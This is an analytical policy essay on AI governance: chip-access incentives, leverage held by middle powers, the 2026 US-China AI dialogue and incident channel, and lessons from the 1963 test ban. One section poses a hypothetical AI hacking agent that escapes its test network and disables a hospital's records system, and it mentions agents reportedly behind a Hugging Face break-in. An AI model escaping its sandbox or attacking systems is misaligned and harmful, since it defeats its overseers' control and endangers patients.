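Both coalitions attract members by offering them something. An agreement that demands sacrifice has to compensate its members or penalize states that stay out. The economist William Nordhaus worked out how to do this for climate change. In a 2014 lecture, he said the Kyoto Protocol failed because there were "no penalties for dropping out" (reported in IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties*, 2014).

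Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a *climate club* whose members cut their emissions and put a small tariff on imports from countries that stay outside. He used economic theory and an empirical model to compare this with coalitions that do not penalize outsiders. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties made a large coalition with deep cuts stable.

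The earlier ten-state example of free-riding shows why. Restraint costs a state 3.5 and gives every state 1. Now suppose each club member also charges a tariff that costs each outsider 0.5. The table shows one state's choice, assuming that existing members stay in the club.

| States already in the club | Staying out, no tariff | Staying out, with tariff | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
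| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Without a tariff, a state is always better off by 2.5 if it stays out of the club. With a tariff, the penalty for staying out grows as the club grows, because more members charge it. Once six states are in, each of the others gains by joining. When every state has joined, none pays the tariff, and a state that left would go from 6.5 to 4.5.

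The hard part is getting the first six members. A minimum participation clause set at seven would help, since a club of seven is stable. Each member's tariff must also cost an outsider at least about 0.28. If it cost only 0.25, a state facing nine members would get 6.75 by staying out and 6.5 by joining, so even the full club would be unstable.

Barrett doubts punishment in general because it can hurt the countries that impose it, as tariffs can. Nordhaus proposes keeping the tariffs small. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for using trade to penalize countries outside a treaty. Its members agreed to stop trading ozone-depleting chemicals, the products the treaty regulated, with non-members. A safety club that withheld AI chips from non-members would be doing something similar.

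### Could access to chips or models do the same work?

Withholding chips looks like a stronger inducement to join a coalition than a tariff. A country that cannot buy chips loses much more than one that faces a tariff of a few per cent on its exports, and there are few suppliers. But a penalty encourages a state to join only if joining ends the penalty.

There is no safety agreement that China could sign to have the existing American export controls lifted. China has been unable to buy ASML's most advanced machines since 2019, and Washington has restricted its purchases of high-end Nvidia chips since October 2022. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times before the September 2026 summit, expected the United States to concede nothing on export controls. If he is right, the controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to accept a safety rule.

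Penalties also lose force when the target finds substitutes. According to Asia Times, Chinese companies responded to the controls with smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and *distillation* (training a model on a better model's answers). The first two still depend on foreign hardware, so the controls have not lost all their effect. But each year of restriction gives Beijing more reason to build its own supply, which will make later threats to withhold chips less effective.

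A rival bloc can supply substitutes as well. In the ten-state example, if a competing coalition replaces half of what an outsider loses, the outsider's loss per club member falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and at that level even the full club collapses. Something like this could happen if the United States offered chips on strict safety terms while China offered capable open models without any. A poorer country whose main aim is access would choose China's offer, and American companies would press Washington to relax its terms.

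A country that receives large numbers of advanced chips as a reward for joining an AI safety agreement may become able to train dangerous systems itself. Nordhaus's tariff does not have this problem, because it punishes countries for polluting and lifting it does not cause pollution. The safest reward is therefore one that its providers can withdraw. A company can cut off customers who use its model over the internet, but it cannot take back a model file once somebody has downloaded it. Chips fall in between, because a supplier can stop deliveries and refuse repairs, but chips already delivered keep working.

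Access to a club's chips and models is a useful incentive for some states and a much weaker one for others. A state with no advanced AI industry wants chips and models badly and cannot easily replace them. In return for access, it could take on supporting duties, such as checking who rents its data centres. An AI-capable state that refuses to join is more dangerous, but it can also more easily do without what the club withholds. The United States is an extreme case, because a club without it would have few advanced models to withhold and would have to rely for leverage on the companies that make US chips and supply the chipmaking equipment.

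### What middle powers could do

Those companies are in middle powers, so some researchers hope that these states could act for themselves. The research is young. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the literature has grown quickly, although scholars disagree about what a middle power is. It also includes Leicht's critique of the theory of how these states are supposed to improve AI governance.

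Nordhaus's logic can extend to the four states whose exports matter most to both leading powers: the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. They would first have to agree on a demand, preferably one they could check compliance with. Asking both powers to report serious AI incidents would be modest, but asking them to stop training above a certain level of capability would be much harder, since the four would need some way to inspect data centres in other countries. An informal agreement would be enough, and it could include Taiwan.

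Next they would set a date after which they would refuse new orders from any country that had not accepted. They hold different parts of the same supply chain, so a refusal by any one of them would cause serious shortages. This makes the threat powerful, but it also creates a new kind of free-riding, because each of the four would prefer that another refuse and take the blame. A minimum participation clause naming all four would deal with this, since no state could leave refusing to the others.

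Other countries could then add pressure through their markets. The EU's AI Act gives it the best tools for this, and a company shut out of the European market would lose a lot of revenue. Britain and Canada have strong researchers and could offer them work in publicly funded safety institutes. Talent is the weakest of these forms of leverage, because researchers choose their own employers and the leading companies pay far more.

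If either leading power refused, a slow contest would follow. Existing data centres would keep running, so the embargo would limit growth in computing power but do little to prevent a dangerous system from being trained on existing hardware. Meanwhile the four would lose sales in their most valuable industry and be open to retaliation. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence, and Washington could cut off the American components in ASML's machines. China could restrict rare earth exports to the four, as it already does with the United States, or close its market to their companies.

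Whether a supplier should take that risk depends on how much difference it expects to make. As an illustration, if a supplier values a safety agreement at 10 and expects to lose 2 from retaliation and missed sales, taking part is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an agreement by more than 20 percentage points. If the supplier expects to lose 5, the increase must be more than 50 points. The loss would come soon and fall on known companies, while the whole world would share the benefit.

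Recent behaviour suggests that the governments concerned would not impose an embargo. Wilkinson and colleagues find that middle powers are less willing to adopt strict rules because they fear losing access to the best AI. They write that the EU has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness, partly for fear of an American backlash, and that the British government promised AI regulation but then concentrated on attracting American investment. Japan and South Korea, two of the four suppliers, joined Pax Silica on its first day. All this happened without anyone threatening an embargo, and governments that already give way to milder pressure are unlikely to start one.

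The same leverage could be more useful for joining an agreement made by the leading powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) initially puts the United States and China in charge of the draft agreement's executive council, but says that other states with "specific leverage over AI development" may be added. The Netherlands would have a good claim to such a seat without having to stop any deliveries.

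### Can rival coalitions carry safety rules later?

The case for patience is that coalitions built on their members' interests last, and that governments used to working together can add duties later. Pax Silica's members need to know where sensitive parts come from and who receives them, and officials who can trace a shipment of chips for economic reasons could also trace it for safety. Similarly, an organisation that helps 38 countries write their AI policies could one day help them write rules on reporting incidents.

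This is plausible for such supporting duties because they place little burden on members, but much less plausible for limits on what members may build. States joined one coalition for secure supplies and the other for access to technology, and a strict safety rule could reduce both. The AI Opportunity Statement, whose signatories rejected strict regulation, would be another obstacle for Pax Silica. The signatories could still argue that a rule against catastrophic risks is not the kind of regulation they rejected, but a government that disliked the rule could cite the statement against it.

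Separate coalitions may also make a common agreement harder to write. Even friendly safety institutes struggled to get matching scores from the same model. China's new organisation intends to align technical standards among its members. If it develops methods for testing dangerous capabilities without comparing them with the institutes' methods, the two groups could set limits that are worded the same but mean different things. Kenya belongs to both groups, so at least one government could raise the problem in each, although it has little influence over the companies whose models need testing.

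Rival blocs have not so far prevented the United States and China from dealing with each other directly, and rivalry can occasionally push them together. Their September 2026 talks on AI went ahead soon after both coalitions had expanded. Alarm about what the newest models could do in cyberattacks is a better explanation for the talks than the one given by Chinese state media and commentators. Asia Times reported their claim that Washington sought the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after the partnerships announced in Shanghai. The dates count against this claim, because Trump said in July that he and Xi had already discussed AI in Beijing in May, two months before anyone signed the Shanghai agreement.

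## The United States and China: from the 2024 talks to the 2026 incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In the two and a half years since, the governments have published a statement on nuclear weapons and agreed to create a dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They have disclosed very little about how the channel would work.

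### From Geneva to Washington

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. The Geneva meeting lasted one day. The Americans, from the White House and the State Department, raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

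Presidents Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its published account of the meeting, so each can cite the other's account. The affirmation required little of either country, because neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also did not cover AI systems that detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, although a president with minutes to decide would depend heavily on them.

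President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the subject. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society attributes part of the momentum to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. She writes that Beijing at first saw the claims about Mythos as American hype or a pretext to restrict Chinese access, but then began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. This worry gave China a reason to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. The summit created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but the AI protocol remained under discussion.

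Economic officials then took it up. American and Chinese negotiators met to discuss trade on the weekend before the September summit, held during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports in a single line that they also discussed AI. According to Berkowitz, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on the incident channel at those meetings. Kelly and colleagues note that American officials announced the plan before the leaders met.

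### Two texts and two names

The White House published its version of the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which are only a few lines long.

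| | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

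The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China did not confirm this. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "artificial intelligence".

The two names could cause confusion, since most researchers use "super intelligence" more narrowly than the Trump administration does. An official who read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense would conclude that nothing so far had been worth a call. The two governments could avoid the problem by listing the kinds of incident they mean, whichever name they use.

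Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first. The governments may have been counting the conversation between their trade negotiators, which would mean they define a round of the dialogue loosely.

They also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Yeni Şafak reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called it a pathway to "global AI for good and for all" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump rejects global rules, but both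 governments can still support a warning line. They would probably disagree if the talks turned to who else should be bound by the results.

### What happened in November

Earlier in November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). He also said either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

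Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and discussed AI. It is much less clear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place, because news reports from Shenzhen mention no separate session, delegations or document. Other US-China talks that month were better documented. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Both militaries also described their own talks in Shanghai. Officials may have met on AI without publicity, the governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough, or the round may have been postponed.

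Accounts of what the leaders agreed also vary. Trump, who spoke against global regulation the same day, told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At a press conference on 20 November, he said they had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

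The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the phrase they have used since May. On AI, it reports only Xi's appeal for coordination on safety and human control, and does not say that Trump agreed or that the two leaders created anything.

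In September, both governments said they had agreed to establish a way of notifying each other. The Straits Times describes what they had after Shenzhen as an agreement "in principle to explore" one. The newspaper's wording may be looser than the governments', but it does not suggest that much happened between September and Shenzhen.

### Did the leaders agree to keep humans in charge of military AI?

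The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent made the boldest claim about it, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then made a narrower claim, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both quotations are in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

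The first version would cover a ship's automatic defences and a drone choosing its target, while the second would allow both as long as a person had started the larger operation. Neither defines "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but has little control over the result.

No official text confirms either version. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Xi's call for AI to remain under human control is compatible with Bessent's claim, but Xinhua does not connect Xi's call with weapons or military operations. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

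Bessent was on the trip and had little reason to invent the exchange, so the leaders probably said something like it. But an understanding that only one side has described is weaker than the one from Lima, even though it covers more. No one can expect a Chinese general to follow it if the Chinese government has never mentioned it. Both countries also declined to sign similar written principles at A Coruña in February 2026.

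Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends if nobody has defined which decisions must stay with people. Liao also concedes that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start or prolong a war, which makes it hard to say where the limits should be.

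### An AI agent in a hospital network

The incident channel is easier to judge with an example. Suppose an American company is testing an agent on hacking tasks. The agent escapes the test network and within hours breaks into the computers of a hospital in China, where its activity shuts down the patient records system. The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health portal make the escape and break-in plausible. The table shows how much of the response the two governments have publicly settled.

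| Step | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting the break-in | Left to companies and victims |
| The company's report to its government | Left to domestic rules; no common requirement |
| Threshold for a notice | "Serious" incidents, undefined |
| Who contacts whom | Undefined |
| What the notice discloses | Undefined |
| How the recipient can check it | Undefined |

The hospital would know first that something was wrong, but not what had caused it. The company might take much longer to realise that its own agent was responsible. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on the Hugging Face incident describes such a delay. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Bessent has described a channel for warnings from the country whose model is involved.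 With a delay like that, it would be more useful for the affected country to ask the other whether one of its models was responsible.

The company must then tell its government. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts losing control of a model only if somebody was hurt, so a break-in that only disrupted the records system might not qualify. The report goes to a state emergency office that does not deal with Beijing. Chinese rules require network operators, such as the hospital, to report serious cyber incidents within hours. The Chinese government could therefore spend days investigating an apparent attack from the United States before anyone in Washington hears of it.

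Experts disagree about what should trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, Triolo's trigger would require notice at the intrusion, when the hospital could still remove it, while Chan's would require notice only when the records system failed. The earlier trigger is better for patients, but it could produce so many alerts about trivial intrusions that recipients stop paying attention. A reasonable compromise would be to require early notice only for a short list of targets, such as hospitals, power grids and military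 networks.

The channel would need suitable staff in both countries. Bessent has led the talks for the United States, and according to Bloomberg's report in Mint his counterpart has been He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy. Neither is the right person to discuss server logs, and because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, each country would need staff on duty around the clock. Triolo suggests technical staff in existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach the two leaders quickly. The American safety institute could plausibly host the American end. The choice is less clear in China, where the association that represents AI safety research abroad is not a government agency.

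The caller must decide how much to disclose. The hospital needs to know which flaw the agent used, which passwords it stole and how to cut it off, but some of this is dangerous to share. If American hospitals have the same unfixed flaw, describing it to the Chinese government gives that government a way to break into them. The company will not want to reveal what its unreleased model can do, and Washington may not want to admit that the same agent broke into other places. This is a smaller version of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe in arms inspections, where the openness that would reassure the other side may also help it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

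Finally, Beijing has to decide whether to believe the call. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that the break-in was deliberate. They expect a call in 90% of genuine accidents, but also in 80% of deliberate attacks, since an apology could help conceal an attack. The call therefore lowers their estimate only to 28%. If the caller also hands over the stolen passwords and a way to shut the agent out, which a real attacker would do only one time in ten, the estimate falls to about 5%.

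So the help that comes with a warning matters more than the statement that the incident was an accident. On the same numbers, if Washington stays silent, the suspicion rises from 30% to 46%, because officials who expect a call will notice that none has come. Promising to warn a rival therefore makes a government's silence look worse, even though it will sometimes be silent only because the company has not told it anything.

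The case is harder if the model is Chinese, because Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download. If somebody in a third country used one to build the agent, the Chinese developer would have no logs, and Beijing would know no more about the attack than Washington did. Bessent has alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models played a part in cyberattacks. Both September texts leave open whether such an attack is an incident that China should report or one that the two governments should investigate together.

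### Two older channels

Officials and reporters often compare the channel with the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could take around twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. The two governments signed a short memorandum in June 1963 and had the line working by the end of August. It was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, and the written messages gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested the line constantly to make sure it worked.

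American and Soviet leaders first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Soviet ships nearby could see where the aircraft went, so Moscow could check the claim. Beijing would have no similar way to check a claim about what was happening on an American company's servers.

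When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they did not define which events warranted a message. They did so in 1971, in an agreement on nuclear accidents that required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. This gives some support to the view that the vagueness of September 2026 can be fixed later, although eight years is a long time by the standards of AI.

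The line lasted through the worst years of the Cold War because each side wanted it most when relations were bad. China has not always treated such links this way. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China refused the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

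The talks on safety at sea followed the same pattern over a longer period. The two countries signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998 to prevent accidents and miscalculation between their ships and aircraft. China suspended the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The officers responsible for discussing dangerous encounters did not meet for about twenty months, a period that began with large Chinese military exercises around Taiwan. China suspended the talks as a protest, and it had little to lose by doing so because it believed that the United States wanted them more.

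A dispute about Taiwan could stop the AI dialogue in the same way. Xi raised the island in Shenzhen alongside AI, and asked the United States to avoid major disruptions to the relationship. The incident channel is more likely to survive such a dispute, since a government whose hospitals are failing wants an answer whatever it thinks of the other side. Its chances would improve if technical staff ran it separately from the dialogue, so that cancelling a meeting did not also close the channel. The September texts list the two separately but do not say whether one could continue without the other.

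The maritime talks, held twice a year since 2024, also provide some encouragement. A new round in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, during the leaders' meeting, produced an agenda for the 2027 working groups. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, although the Chinese statement gave few details. If the militaries sign it, the officials building the AI channel will have a recent example to copy.

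### The chip controls of November 2026

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the countries to which shipments now need a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil had signed up to China's new AI organisation in July. China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met.

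The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Bloomberg's report in Mint. Bessent therefore runs a department that helped write the latest restriction on China's computing power, and he also leads the talks on warning China about AI accidents. Holding both roles lets him keep the two policies from conflicting by mistake, but it also makes it easy for Beijing to treat them as one negotiation and slow down the channel to get a concession on chips.

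So far Beijing has kept them apart. It did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting or the naval talks in Shanghai, and its account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention chips. Washington showed some restraint too. HeadTopics cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher limits, and quotes him as saying "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". Tougher limits may also hurt Chinese buyers less than they once would have. Bessent says that they have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own.

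The restraint may not last. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen, a scholar at a Beijing think tank, said that the United States must take concrete steps to address the problems it has created. At his press conference on 20 November, Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, although he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers. The trade truce, which has held back the most damaging measures on both sides, expires on 10 January 2027. If the two governments let it lapse, the incident channel will be seriously tested for the first time, possibly before they have decided who will answer calls.

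The chip controls also conflict with an honest exchange about incidents, because the controls exist to keep China behind and the exchange would show each side how far ahead or behind the other is. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether their disclosures about a powerful model will help Washington choose its next restriction. A mutual promise not to use incident reports for export controls would help, but it would be very hard to check.

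### A first step or close to the limit?

Several researchers think a modest start is worthwhile in itself. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. LaRoche calls a hotline a step in the right direction. Wang Zichen, of the same Beijing think tank as He Weiwen, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship.

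Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, is more doubtful. He said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. Chan agrees that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He attributes the progress so far to Trump's confidence in the American lead, which gives Trump room to approve talks. If he is right, the talks could suffer when a Chinese company releases a model that matches the best American ones.

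The two groups partly agree. McGuire thinks dialogue can help each government understand the risks and build some confidence, and nobody on the hopeful side predicts limits on what either country may build. They differ on whether a warning line leads to broader agreements. The 1963 hotline led to the 1971 accidents agreement, and some researchers have drafted proposals under which the United States and China would jointly halt the most advanced AI work. The maritime talks are evidence against such progress, since after almost thirty years they still deal with the same kind of encounter between the same two navies.

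McGuire's view fits the evidence from November better. The leaders met, both wanted to show results, and they had two months to prepare, yet they announced no contact point, no definition of an incident and no joint text on AI. Relations were good enough for the two governments to agree on all three, since none requires either side to slow down or open a laboratory. Their absence could mean that neither leader wanted more than the announcement, or that the governments lack the domestic reporting rules a channel would need, a practical problem that time and unofficial expert meetings could solve.

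Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough capacity to "reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump is hosting at his golf club near Miami. By then the two governments could at least name the offices that would send and receive a warning, and run a test message between them, without revealing anything about their AI systems.

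## The 1963 test ban: three nuclear powers bypass a stalled negotiation

Within seven weeks of agreeing on their hotline in June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a much more ambitious agreement with Britain. The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended the three countries' nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A committee of eighteen countries in Geneva had tried and failed for over a year to agree on a ban on all tests. The three powers moved the talks to Moscow, left out underground tests and settled the text in ten days.

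### Five years of argument about inspections

Fear of fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions, made the talks urgent. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. One American test in the Pacific in 1954 was a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

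The three nuclear powers suspended their tests in late 1958 and began negotiating a complete ban in Geneva. They negotiated without other countries for more than three years but failed to agree. The suspension ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee took up the subject in March 1962. Its members were five NATO countries, five countries from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned countries (ADST, 2016). France left its seat empty.

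The dispute in both forums was about underground tests. An explosion in the open air releases debris that the wind carries across borders, but from far away an underground explosion may look like a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. The two sides' positions on the number of visits came closer over time but never met:

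| Date | US position (visits per year) | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7, with Britain | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | Willing to drop the issue | None |

They also disagreed about the number of automatic earthquake-monitoring stations. U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), an official history, records that the Soviet Union would accept three, while the United States and Britain wanted seven. President Kennedy was privately willing to reduce the number of inspections to six or even five if the Soviets agreed on how inspectors would work.

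Though small, the gap between seven inspections and three mattered if inspectors had little idea where to look. The American figure of 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors in Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If ten of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 visits would have had a 90% chance of catching at least one test, seven visits 53% and three visits 27%. In practice, intelligence reports would have improved the odds.

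The number of earthquakes mattered just as much. With 50 unidentified tremors instead of 100, three visits would have a 50% chance of catching one of the ten tests, nearly as good as seven visits with 100 tremors. American officials greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Burr and Montford explain that the US Air Force kept the underlying work so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Soviet delegates had rightly challenged the estimate, but the Americans had no strong reason to trust them.

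The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had another reason to resist inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of exposure can make arms control impossible. Khrushchev's fear was reasonable, since President Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to open Soviet society to outside observers.

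### Ten days in Moscow

In January 1959, John McCone, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, had already suggested leaving underground tests out of a ban. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called it politically impossible, because the Soviets could break off the talks and blame Washington. Eisenhower nevertheless proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that April. The United States raised the idea again in 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev kept rejecting it.

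After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev gave up his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, though the two sides continued to argue about how many there should be. In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow. At the end of May, 34 US senators proposed a resolution for a partial ban, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Secret messages between the three leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy on 10 June improved relations further. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly accepted a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because it would avoid the question of inspections.

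Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain met Khrushchev on 15 July. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks reports that Khrushchev immediately withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The envoys replied that they preferred a complete ban but would accept a partial one as "a first step". Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances and limits on military budgets, but he did not insist on either. He agreed not to name France as a founding member after Harriman accepted that it was important for France to join later.

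The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July and their governments signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

The same three countries had tried on their own to negotiate a ban on all tests between 1958 and 1962 and failed, so the small size of the group does not by itself explain their success in 1963. The difference was that Khrushchev now accepted the narrower treaty. Having only three parties still helped them finish quickly. The non-aligned countries wanted a complete ban and would probably have objected to leaving out underground tests, but they had no say in the Moscow talks.

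### Why the ban needed no inspectors

The treaty covered only tests that each power could detect from outside the others' territory. Aircraft could collect radioactive particles over the ocean, and other instruments could pick up the sound and electromagnetic pulse of an explosion. The United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions in space a week after the treaty took effect.

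Underground tests stayed legal provided they did not spread radioactive debris outside the testing country's territory, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Other countries can check this condition too, by sampling their own air.

Several features of nuclear testing made such a treaty possible. Most importantly, an explosion in the open produces evidence that a government cannot keep within its borders, so neither side had to let the other into its laboratories or test sites. Governments owned the weapons and could stop testing by giving an order. They could also keep developing weapons through underground tests, at greater expense. Because fallout reached people's food, many voters who knew little about nuclear strategy wanted the tests to stop. A treaty on an activity that is easy to hide, or that has no acceptable substitute, would have to solve problems that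 the three powers avoided.

### Open to all states, but without France and China

The treaty could take effect once the three founders had ratified it. This minimum participation clause covered every state whose restraint the others were waiting for, and no other state could block the treaty. The founders then opened it to all countries. A state could sign in Washington, London or Moscow, so it did not have to deal with a government that refused to recognise it.

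Burr and Montford count 108 countries that signed the treaty, and about 125 are members today. Most gave up nothing, since they had no nuclear weapons to test. Their membership still mattered politically because it made atmospheric testing look like a violation of a general rule, not just of a bargain between the superpowers.

France and China refused to sign. France had only recently tested its first bomb, China was about to test one, and both regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy. The treaty's founders had already carried out hundreds of atmospheric tests, while a newcomer that joined would have had to test its weapons underground, which was harder and more expensive.

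China also believed, with good reason, that the treaty was directed against it. Harriman reported from Moscow that Khrushchev hoped to isolate China as the only country refusing to cooperate. Kennedy had told Harriman to find out whether the Soviets would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The small meeting made it easier to discuss this sensitive subject, but it also gave China, which was absent, a reason to distrust the treaty.

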